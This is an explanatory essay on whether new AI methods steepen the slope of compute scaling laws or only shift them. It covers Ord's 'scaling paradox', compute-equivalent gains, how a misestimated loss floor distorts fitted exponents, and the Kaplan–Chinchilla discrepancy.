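# Does a new AI paradigm change the slope of scaling curves, or only shift them?

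## The claim that a real insight changes the slope

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict an AI model's performance from the resources spent on training it. The best-known ones describe large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which learn by repeatedly guessing the next piece of a text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOPs (one FLOP is one addition or multiplication). Loss measures the model's prediction error on text held out of training, and lower is better. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical p of about 0.25%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%.

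At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute grew, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, its depth against its width for instance, hardly mattered by comparison. The usual way to write such a law for compute is

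L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ)

Here L(C) is the loss a model reaches when its developers divide compute C between model size and data to minimize that loss (compute-optimal training). E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which should remain however large the compute budget grows, because nobody can guess every next word of a text. The rest of the loss, A·C^(−γ), is reducible. The coefficient A sets its size at a given budget, and the scaling exponent γ sets how fast it shrinks as the budget grows.

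Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without a floor, with γ = 0.050, although they remarked that the curve had to flatten before it reached zero. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after its model, includes a floor E and separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D: loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β. Compute C is roughly 6ND, and minimising the loss for a fixed C gives a best N that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a best D that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). With these values, both terms shrink at the same rate, which gives the one-variable law above with γ = αβ/(α+β). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) does the same minimisation and notes that α and β are about equal in practice, so γ is about half of either.

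Researchers nearly always draw these laws on two logarithmic axes, where each step along an axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed amount. Subtract the floor, take logarithms, and the law becomes

log(L − E) = log A − γ·log C

This is a straight line whose steepness is γ. A smaller A shifts the line down without changing its slope, while a larger γ makes it steeper. If the plot shows total loss, including the floor, the line flattens at large budgets.

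With γ = 0.05, the line is very shallow. Halving the reducible loss requires multiplying compute by a factor k such that k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^20, or about a million. Ten times the compute removes only 11% of the reducible loss. If γ were 0.10, halving the reducible loss would take 2^10, or about a thousand, times the compute.

A change in A looks modest next to that. Suppose a new method reaches every level of loss with a third of the compute. Its compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the older method, is then 3 at every budget. In the formula, this multiplies A by 3^(−0.05), or 0.95. The method saves compute, but halving the loss again still takes a million times the compute.

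### A test for "fundamental"

Many researchers doubt that scaling up present methods will ever produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. They say a fundamental new insight or a new paradigm is needed. Neither phrase has an agreed test, so a sceptic can classify as engineering the same advance that an enthusiast calls a paradigm shift.

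The slope of the scaling curve is one possible test of whether an advance is a real insight. Researchers would train models by the old method and the new one at several compute budgets, fit a line to each set of results, and compare the exponents. Under this test, an advance that raises the exponent counts as a deeper insight, while one that changes only the coefficient counts as engineering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws the same contrast for a line that relates a model's general capability to the logarithm of its training compute. A better algorithm adds the same amount of capability at every budget if it shifts the line, but the gain can grow substantially with the budget if it steepens the line. The difference matters for forecasts in which AI systems improve their own software without new hardware.

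Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later the company Safe Superintelligence, is a prominent advocate of looking for new ideas. In a November interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and said the field was going back to research "just with big computers". He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. (At γ = 0.05, a hundredfold increase removes about a fifth of the reducible loss, but we can't tell from the formula how much that would improve abilities.) The Decoder (2025) reported his later clarification that progress from current scaling will not stall, but "something important" will still be missing.

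Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, came close to asking Sutskever whether he meant a steeper slope. Patel said that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, had a power law almost like a law of physics, and he asked what kind of relationship people should look for next. Sutskever didn't name one. He answered that the field had already moved from scaling pre-training to scaling reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, and that the better question was whether there was a more productive way to use the compute.

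Sutskever distinguished two sorts of improvement. A value function, which estimates partway through a task how well the attempt is going, would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he thought the same results could be reached without one, "just more slowly". He saw the fundamental problem as the fact that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His distinction resembles the one between changing a scaling curve's coefficient and changing its exponent. However, he gave no formula, and the slowdown from working without a value function might grow with scale, in which case adding one would also change the slope.

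A slide from his talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 is more directly about slopes. According to *an observation on self play*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the slide plotted animals' brain mass against their body mass. Most species fall along one line, and the hominids follow a steeper one. The post takes this to imply that machine learning also has several scaling laws, of which researchers have so far identified only one. The chart makes that idea intelligible by showing that one lineage left a regular trend for a steeper one, but it is thin evidence about AI. Body mass is not equivalent to a training budget, and each point is a different species rather than the same learner at a larger size.

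### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord made the case from computer science in *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought released in January 2025. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took roughly 4×10^21, 3×10^23 and 2×10^25 FLOPs to train, so each noticeable improvement took about 70 times as much compute as the one before. OpenAI's chart for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis, which means that equal gains in accuracy need exponentially more compute. Ord observes that in computer science this is usually a sign that a problem is intractable, or at least intractable to the approach in use.

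Ord then turns to the law with exponent 0.050. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. On the chart from 2020, halving the loss from 6 to 3 raises the compute required from 10^(−7) to 10^(−1) petaflop/s-days, a factor of a million. (A petaflop/s-day is about 8.6×10^19 FLOPs.) A 20th power is a polynomial, and computer scientists often treat polynomial growth as tractable and exponential growth as intractable, but he replies that the polynomials they have in mind rarely go above the third power.

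Ord cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute grew about fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed to about a third each year. Together these make "effective compute" grow about twelvefold a year, with algorithms contributing about 40% of the growth in logarithmic terms. The slope criterion rests on Ord's claim that these refinements do not improve the scaling behaviour. If higher quality took exponentially more compute before, it still does a year later, and only "the constant out the front" is three times lower. Computer scientists do not count repeated reductions in that constant as great progress when an algorithm still takes exponential time.

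The essay ends by suggesting that such inefficient scaling may mean other approaches scale far better. Ord cites the human mind as evidence that this is possible, since it does not need an internet's worth of text. If someone found a learning architecture with "much stronger returns to scale" and ran it in the industry's data centres, the result would be a step change in capability.

He does not claim that this has to happen, or that progress stops without it. In a forum discussion a year later, Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he wrote that exponential growth in inputs may be masking "fundamental deficiencies in the learning algorithms". He was neutral on whether the official pre-training laws would continue to hold, and he allowed that new kinds of scaling might keep arriving as old ones ran out. The long-run trend would then be made up of stacked S-curves,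 as with Moore's law.

### Where the comparison with computer science strains

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that Ord draws on, compares algorithms as the size of the problem grows without limit. In that limit, the algorithm with the better exponent is always more efficient, whatever the constants. But AI developers work within a finite range of budgets. Compute grew about 5,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, based on the figures above.

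Whether a steeper slope beats a shift depends on how much compute budgets grow. Suppose an old method has a scaling exponent of γ = 0.05 and there are two rival improvements on it. The first cuts the compute needed by a factor of m at every budget. The second matches the old method at today's budget but has a higher exponent, γ′. The second overtakes the first once budgets have grown by a factor of m^(γ/(γ′ − γ)).

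| New exponent γ′ | Growth in compute before it beats a 3× saving | Growth in compute before it beats a 10× saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 59,000× | 10 billion× |
| 0.060 | 243× | 100,000× |
| 0.075 | 9× | 100× |
| 0.100 | 3× | 10× |

If a method raised the exponent by a tenth, compute would have to grow by more than twelve times the factor separating GPT-2 from GPT-4 before the method caught up with a single threefold saving in compute. At four times the compute a year, that would take about eight years, and other people would find further savings in the meantime. A developer choosing between the two would be right to take the threefold saving. If the exponent doubled, however, the steeper method would overtake even a tenfold saving within one model generation. Ord's phrase about much stronger returns plainly refers to changes of this size, and his analogy holds for them even over a finite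 range of compute. It fails for small changes in slope, which a test based only on whether the exponent changed would also count as fundamental.

The constants also keep falling. By Ord's figures, algorithms deliver a threefold saving every year, whereas an algorithms textbook would count such a saving only once. If compute alone grows fourfold a year, the million-fold increase that halves the reducible loss takes ten years. With the yearly saving from algorithms, it takes about five and a half. Ord grants something close to this when he writes that progress looks impressive as a function of time even if it does not as a function of resources. His point about resources stands, but "not great progress" is a harsh description of work that nearly halves the time needed.

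The 20th power also depends on measuring accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, accuracy by that measure doubles, but the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises twentyfold. Neither number is the true measure of quality, so the poor scaling is partly due to the choice of measure and not only to the models. Ord himself says that real-world effects and financial returns may scale much better than the technical measures. He also reads the loss curve in the Chinchilla paper, which bends on logarithmic axes, as a sign of scaling worse than any polynomial, but a floor in the loss produces that kind of bend even when the reducible loss follows a perfect power law. Comparing the slopes of two methods is safer than judging one slope alone, provided that both use the same loss on the same text and treat the floor the same way.

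Computer science has a mixed record of improving exponents. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) summarises a 2021 survey by Sherry and Thompson of 113 algorithm problems. Running times had improved dramatically for about 14% of the problems, and at least as much as Moore's law would have delivered for between 30% and 43%, but around half had barely improved. The paper also cites other work which found that the known algorithm is already asymptotically optimal for about half the problems studied, so no better growth rate is possible. If the analogy with AI holds, some AI problems also scale badly because they are hard, and no insight will change their slope.

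Ord's answer to that worry is the human mind, which learns from far less text than an LLM. But one learner at one level of ability gives only a single point on a curve, which isn't enough to determine the slope. People might learn efficiently because their exponent is better, or because evolution gave them a head start that acts like a lower coefficient. In his interview, Sutskever found the head start plausible for sight, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for many millions of years. He thought it much less plausible for mathematics and programming, which people also learn well but which evolution had no time to prepare them for, and he concluded that people may have better machine learning. He added that neurons may do more computing than is commonly thought, which could complicate that conclusion. Even if he is right, people's advantage could still be a very large constant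 factor rather than a better exponent.

The weakest part of the argument, though, is the unqualified claim that refinements do not change scaling behaviour. That is an empirical question, and a yearly average such as "three times less compute" cannot settle it, because the average already assumes the same saving at every budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes this common assumption for its main estimate and treats a change of slope as an alternative. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also uses a constant multiplier on compute, and argues that progress through the exponent would not alter its results. But when Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models at a range of sizes for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they found evidence that the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, has a different exponent from the older recurrent networks it replaced,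 while many later refinements showed little difference. On that evidence, Ord's premise holds for much of the routine work but not for the transformer, the largest change of architecture in the period.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and calls the constant-multiplier model misspecified based on that result, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one set of small-scale experiments. It also suggests why recent advances might favour large budgets: researchers may have looked for methods that work well at scale because they expected scale to keep growing. If so, the pattern of past gains depends partly on which methods researchers looked for, as well as on which methods exist.

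### Whether a new paradigm means a long wait

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that AGI must be far off if it needs a new paradigm. He asks how much of a new paradigm is needed. By Alexander's account, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still come from deep learning, though not from LLMs, while Gary Marcus expects deep learning's insights to be combined with something else. So the missing idea might be on the scale of the transformer (2017) or of modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

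Alexander then estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last as long again as it already has. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so his median estimate for an equally large advance is nine more years. For an advance as large as deep learning, it is sixteen. The distribution has a long tail, but he gives a 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years and of one the size of deep learning within five. (These numbers match a rule in which the chance of waiting longer than t years, after a years without such an advance, is a/(a + t).) He doesn't expect another long build-up afterwards, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

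The estimate is weak evidence because it draws on only one elapsed interval per type of advance. Alexander uses it mainly as an upper bound, since there are far more AI researchers now than there were. It counters the claim that needing a new paradigm puts AGI safely out of reach, but it doesn't show that the paradigm will come soon.

Alexander and Ord disagree about what the arrival of a new paradigm would look like. Ord imagines a jump in capability when a method with a better slope runs on hardware built for a worse one. Alexander thinks past paradigms mostly let scaling continue after an older method had stopped turning compute into results efficiently, and he expects the next one to start where LLMs leave off, "going at the same rate". In that case, the new method could have a much better exponent than the exhausted one at the same budgets, but a chart of AI capability over time would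 show only the old trend continuing.

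## Measuring an advance by the compute it saves

When two training methods differ in both slope and coefficient, a developer can't tell from either difference alone how much better the new method is at a given budget. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures this. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term to compare improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, such as teaching it to use a calculator or prompting it to reason step by step. Researchers had reported these improvements on different benchmarks (standardised tests), so it was hard to compare ten points of accuracy in mathematics with ten points on a knowledge quiz.

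A researcher trains one model with the old method, using compute C as efficiently as that method allows. A second model, trained with the same compute plus the improvement, scores higher. The researcher then estimates C′, the compute the old method would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results. They looked for small improved models that outperformed larger plain ones, and usually took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. Most of the gains in the survey were more than fivefold and many were more than twentyfold, while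 the additional training typically used less than 1% of the original compute.

| Improvement | Gain in training compute | Cost of running the model, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | unchanged |
| Looking up similar text while predicting | over 43 on one data set; lower on others | under 1.1× |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | about 10× |
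| Submitting the best-rated of 100 solutions | over 26 on one mathematics test | about 200× |
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | unchanged |

These numbers describe models from 2020 to 2023, and some are unreliable even for those models. The ninefold gain from step-by-step reasoning was measured on PaLM, a family of Google models whose largest member had too little training for its size. Scaling PaLM up therefore helped less than it should have, which made the prompting look better. With a different family of models, Davidson and colleagues estimated gains of only 1.2 to 2 times on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the estimate was meaningless because the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one.

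A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends as much on how the old method responds to extra compute as on the new method. On a question-answering test called HotpotQA, a program that lets a model search through possible actions scored 39 points higher than an earlier program. Plain models gained 15 points from a tenfold increase in compute. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 39 points are worth 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the compute. If the tenfold increase had added only 10 points, the same improvement would have been worth about 8,000 times the compute. A very high CEG can simply mean that extra compute does little for the old method on that test.

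### A gain that changes with the budget

Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at a single scale and warned that it might be larger or smaller at others. Gundlach and colleagues expressed the gain as a function, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) explains that one measurement is enough to find f if the gain is scale-independent, because f is then constant. If the gain is scale-dependent, f varies with the compute budget, so researchers have to test the method at many budgets to learn the shape of f. In both cases f is relative to the old method, so choosing a different reference algorithm can change how much progress researchers measure.

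For two power laws with the same floor, f follows from a few lines of algebra. Let the old method reach a loss of E + a·C^(−γ_old) and the new one E + b·C^(−γ_new). The floor cancels when the two losses are equal, which leaves

b·(C/f)^(−γ_new) = a·C^(−γ_old)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/γ_new) · C^(1 − γ_old/γ_new)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and f is a constant, (a/b)^(1/γ). If the new exponent is larger, the power is positive and f grows without limit as C increases. If it is smaller, f shrinks and eventually falls below 1, where the new method needs more compute than the old one to reach the same loss. On logarithmic axes, f appears as the horizontal distance between the two lines at a given loss.

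The formula also shows why coefficients mean little by themselves when the exponents differ. For the LSTM, a recurrent network that predates the transformer, Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 and a coefficient of 39.7. For a modern transformer, they fitted 0.093 and 86.2. The transformer's coefficient is more than twice as large, but this only means that its line would predict a higher reducible loss for a budget of one FLOP. With these values, f is about 7 at 10^16 FLOPs and about 14 at 10^17, and it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

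The smallest difference in slope in the previous section's table is between an old exponent of 0.050 and a new one of 0.055, with the two methods performing equally at today's budget. Since 1 − 0.050/0.055 is 1/11, f is the eleventh root of the growth in compute. After compute grows a millionfold, the gain is 10^(6/11), or about 3.5. It passes a constant threefold gain only after compute has grown by a factor of 3^11, or about 177,000.

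That table gave 59,000. The two figures agree, but they count different budgets. With 59,000 times today's compute, the steeper method reaches the same loss as the one with the constant threefold saving, and the old method would need 177,000 times today's compute to reach it. Davidson's ratio starts from the improved model's budget and compares it with what the old method would need, whereas f starts from the old method's budget and compares it with what the new one needs. The two measures are equal for a constant gain but diverge for a growing one. After a millionfold increase in the budget that each definition starts from, Davidson's ratio is about 4.0 and f is 3.5. Davidson and colleagues pointed out this ambiguity, and anyone comparing published gains has to check which version the researchers used.

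### Changing the measure of performance

The value of f depends only on which models perform equally well. If researchers replace one measure of performance with any strictly increasing function of it, models that tied before still tie, so f is the same at every budget, but the fitted exponents can change. If they square the reducible loss in the example above, the exponents double to 0.100 and 0.110, and f is still the eleventh root of the growth in compute. If they take the logarithm of the reducible loss instead, f is again unchanged, but performance no longer follows a power law, so there are no exponents to compare.

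Reinforcement learning shows why this matters, because its usual scores are often arbitrary. In the video game StarPilot, an agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of a level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman observe in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) that averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 takes little more, so the score rises unevenly with compute. They instead measure an agent's "intrinsic performance", which is the least compute that any model in a chosen family needs to reach the same score.

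On this scale the old method has a slope of 1 by definition. In the example with exponents 0.050 and 0.055, the new method's intrinsic performance grows as C^1.1, since 0.055/0.050 is 1.1. The growth of f depends only on this ratio. Davidson and colleagues note that their measure is a ratio of two intrinsic performances.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) addressed the same difficulty in a different way, by scoring agents with a variant of Elo ratings, which chess uses to turn game results into a measure of strength. The paper found these ratings much more predictable than average game scores, which is a good reason to fit a scaling law to them. However, exponents from studies that measure performance differently may not be comparable, even for the same agents in the same game.

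Asking whether f grows with compute is therefore better than asking whether the exponent changed, because the answer doesn't depend on the units used to express performance. It does depend on what is measured. Two measures that rank models differently can give different values of f, because models that tie on one may not tie on the other. Toolformer is an extreme case, with a gain of over 20 on factual questions and none on translation.

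The estimated gain can likewise depend on whether models are compared by loss, which measures how well they predict text, or by benchmark scores, which here measure how well they answer questions. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) compared a standard transformer with one that gains extra layers partway through training. Measured by loss, the growing model's compute advantage was about 1.6 times at 10^20 FLOPs and 1.8 times at 1.2×10^21. Measured by the compute needed to match the scores of successively larger versions of GPT-3 on the CORE benchmark, it was 2.5 to 3.5 times. The two comparisons use different compute budgets, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since extrapolating the loss curves to 10^25 FLOPs gives an advantage of only 2.7 times. Chen and colleagues also found that the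 growing model did slightly better on such benchmarks than a standard transformer with the same loss.

### Gains that are neither a shift nor a tilt

Chen and colleagues plot the gain against compute and interpret a flat curve as a sign of a better coefficient and a rising curve as a sign of a better exponent. This is correct if both scaling curves are power laws with the same floor. Otherwise, the gain can rise without any simple change in the exponent.

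The best-documented example is a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, while the Chinchilla paper recommended increasing size and data about equally. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla law was correct and calculated how much extra compute the older advice would require. Under that advice, the model-size term and the data term shrink at different rates, so the reducible loss is a sum of two power laws and its line bends. By their formula, switching to the newer advice saves a factor of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOPs, almost nothing at 10^19, about 3.4 at 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. This becomes an ordinary difference in slope only at very large compute budgets, where the data term dominates. The calculation is hypothetical, because it is unclear which recipe many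 developers were following. The network is the same under both recipes, and f grows because the older one uses additional compute inefficiently.

A lower floor has a more drastic effect. Suppose an old and a new method both have an exponent of 0.15, but the old one has a floor of 1.7 and the new one a floor of 1.6. If the new method has a loss of 2.1 today, its reducible loss is 0.5, and it reaches a loss of 1.7 when that has shrunk to 0.1, which takes about 46,000 times today's compute. From then on the old method can't match it at any budget, and Davidson's ratio is infinite. The function f stays finite, because it starts from a budget at which the old method does reach the loss in question. But it ends up growing in direct proportion to that budget, because the new method never needs more than about 46,000 times today's compute to match the old one.

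Whether this can happen to language models depends on what the floor represents. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a limit set by the text, so they use the same value for every method. But a method's curve can also level off above that limit. A model that sees only the previous word can never use anything earlier in the sentence, no matter how much compute goes into training it, so a method that reads the whole sentence would have a lower floor. Telling a lower floor from a steeper slope requires precise estimates of where each curve levels off, which are hard to get from a finite range of compute budgets.

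Curves can also cross, so the method that is better at large budgets looks worse at small ones. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues looked for this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) by training small language models at two sizes. Techniques they expected to help mainly at scale hurt the smaller model and had little net effect on the larger one. This is consistent with a crossing but does not demonstrate one, because they tested only two sizes and the gain at the larger size was not clearly above 1. They also cite earlier research that found LSTMs more efficient than transformers at small scales. The lines Gundlach and colleagues fitted would cross at about 10^13 FLOPs, but that is a thousandth of the smallest budget in their fit, so the crossing is an extrapolation.

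Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that, if such methods exist, a laboratory that tests ideas at one small compute budget before scaling them up will discard some of its best ones. A laboratory could also make the opposite mistake and keep a method that helps only at small budgets. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that removing low-quality text from the training data helps at small budgets but does harm at large ones, and that the best policy is eventually not to filter at all. In that case, f starts above 1 and falls below it as the budget grows.

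Some improvements have no CEG. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that combined copies of GPT-4 with web search and laboratory equipment to plan and carry out the synthesis of chemicals. A language model alone produces only text, so no amount of training compute would let it do the same, and there is no C′ to put in the ratio. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one such system with another instead. That would measure progress among these systems but leave out the initial gain from combining a language model with tools.

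This gap makes it harder to recognise new paradigms by their compute savings, since one thing people expect from a new paradigm is an ability that no earlier method had. It is also hard to tell which advances fall into the gap. When the old method fails at every budget anyone has tried, it may be incapable of the task, or it may need a budget ten times larger. For GPT-4 and the laboratory equipment, the answer is obvious from the design. For an ability such as long chains of reasoning it isn't, so the compute saving could be infinite or merely large.

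### Costs outside the count of training operations

A CEG counts only arithmetic operations during training, so it misses other savings, such as time. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, a faster way of running a central step of the transformer. It reduces training time and energy use without changing the number of FLOPs, so its CEG, strictly counted, is exactly 1. A CEG also misses part of the transformer's own advantage. As Sanderson and colleagues explain, a recurrent network must process a text one token at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens at once and so makes better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. Two models trained with equal FLOPs may therefore take very different amounts of time. Chen and colleagues found that their growing transformer's advantage increased with scale in both FLOPs and wall-clock time.

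Published estimates sometimes mix these units. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 11 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, by comparing the hours of chip time used to train it with those for Meta's Llama 3.1. They acknowledge that the models were trained on different chips and differed in many other ways. DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only a small part of its network for each token. This keeps the FLOPs low, but the whole network must still be held in memory and needs fast connections between chips, and neither requirement affects the CEG.

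Measuring an advance by the compute it saves can also miss gains in reliability. According to Gundlach and colleagues, some changes to normalisation (the rescaling of signals inside a network) and to the learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each training adjustment should be) save few FLOPs but make training more stable. A comparison between two finished models ignores the compute used in failed runs, and avoiding those failures can be the larger saving when one run costs many millions of dollars.

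The compute needed to run a model after training can reverse a comparison. In the mathematics example from the table, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion by submitting the best-rated of 100 solutions. This saved a factor of 26 in training compute, but producing and rating the solutions multiplied the compute per answer by about 200. The larger model, in proportion to its size, needs only about 29 times as much compute per answer as the small one did originally, so the improved small model uses roughly seven times as much per question as the larger one. That is worthwhile for a few hard problems, but a company that answers millions of questions a day would do better to train the larger model.

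## Why the same points can support different slopes

An exponent comes from a fit, and the fit depends on choices unrelated to how good the training method is. In the simplest procedure, researchers take the lowest loss reached at each compute budget, subtract a floor, and fit a straight line to the points on logarithmic axes. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the LSTM and the transformer this way.

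Many other studies use a procedure from the Chinchilla paper that estimates all five constants in the formula loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β at once, by looking for the values whose predictions come closest to the measured losses. Each error is the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss, and large errors count for less than they would if squared, so a few odd runs don't dominate. A program starts from 4,500 combinations of guesses, improves each one until small changes stop helping, and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) points out that this search may miss the best fit and doesn't show when very different values would fit almost as well.

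### When the floor is wrong

Suppose two methods both have a true exponent of 0.10. At today's budget, the old method has a reducible loss of 1.0 and the new one has 0.9. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is (1.0/0.9)^(1/0.10), or about 2.9, at every budget.

Now suppose the researchers set the floor 0.2 too high, so they believe the reducible losses are 0.8 and 0.7. The measured loss still falls by the same amount as compute grows, but that amount is a larger share of the loss they think is reducible. If the true reducible loss is R and the floor is too high by δ, the slope they find near today's budget is γ·R/(R − δ), which is 0.125 for the old method and 0.129 for the new one.

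| Assumed floor | Apparent slope, old method | Apparent slope, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 too high for both | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| 0.2 too low for both | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| 0.2 too high for the new method only | 0.100 | 0.129 |

A pure constant-factor saving now looks like a steeper slope. If the researchers extend the two lines to a million times today's compute, they will predict a gain of about 4.1, but the true gain is still 2.9. The error is worse if they fit a separate floor for each method and get only one of them wrong, as in the last row. The new method then appears to have a much better exponent, but its fitted curve levels off at a higher loss, so the fit also implies that the old method will eventually do better.

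Comparing the compute each method uses to reach the same loss avoids the problem, because it doesn't require knowing the floor. The ratio is 2.9 at every loss that both methods reached. Any forecast beyond that range still requires a floor.

Gundlach and colleagues list published floors for web text that range from 1.68 to 2.01. They assumed 1.9, repeated their fits with values from 1.6 to 2.2, and found relatively little effect on the exponents. One reason is that their models were small. The losses they compared were 2.5 to 3.4 above the floor, where setting the floor 0.2 too high inflates a slope by only 6% to 9%. Large models are much closer to the floor. By the Chinchilla formula, the Chinchilla model's loss was only about 0.23 above it, so setting the floor 0.1 too high would inflate the slope there by nearly 80%.

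### Kaplan against Chinchilla

The best-known dispute over a scaling exponent was about how to divide additional compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger, train it on only 1.9 times as much text, and stop well before the loss levels off. Developers at the time did something close to this. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter and the largest PaLM model on 1.44.

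The Chinchilla paper estimated both exponents at about 0.5, based on more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. Ten times the compute should then go into a model 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much text. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and four times as much data, and it did better on a large range of tests.

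Both groups trained transformers on text but got very different exponents. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) found that most of the difference arose because Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding out of their counts of parameters and compute. The embedding is the table that turns each token into numbers. It is a negligible part of a large model, but it makes up about half of a model that has 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial results for models of the sizes Kaplan had used. When they left out the embedding, as Kaplan had, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embedding from the same runs.

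*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) repeated the original experiment on two collections of web text, using over 900 training runs, and then corrected it one step at a time.

| Recipe | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
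| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no such lowering | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out undercounts compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the entire best training run for some small models. The batch size, the amount of text processed before each adjustment to the model, was also so large that the smallest models were adjusted only a few hundred times. The Chinchilla paper had suggested instead that Kaplan's group had not matched the learning rate's decline to the length of each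 run, but fixing this made little difference.

These mistakes tilted the line because they all affected small models most. A mistake that affected every budget by the same factor would only have shifted it. The tilted lines still fit the data closely, and every fit in the table has an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.993. For the uncorrected recipe on RefinedWeb, the 95% confidence interval was 0.82 to 0.85, far from the corrected value of 0.50, because such an interval accounts for noise in the measurements but not for mistakes in the recipe.

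The same mistakes can distort loss curves. Porian and colleagues found that the better warmup and the tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small budgets but hardly at all at large ones. A laboratory that tunes its new method only at large budgets will therefore measure too steep a slope. They also found that lowering the learning rate over each run helped more as compute grew and seemed to make the loss fall faster with compute, though few people would consider this change a new paradigm.

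The published exponents for the loss itself were even further apart. Pearce and Song compare Kaplan's 0.057 (0.050 after adjusting for batch size) with 0.155 to 0.178 from the Chinchilla data. When they left the embedding out of their simulated Chinchilla results and fitted a power law without a floor, the exponent was only 0.066 to 0.069, so the same underlying law can appear to have either slope.

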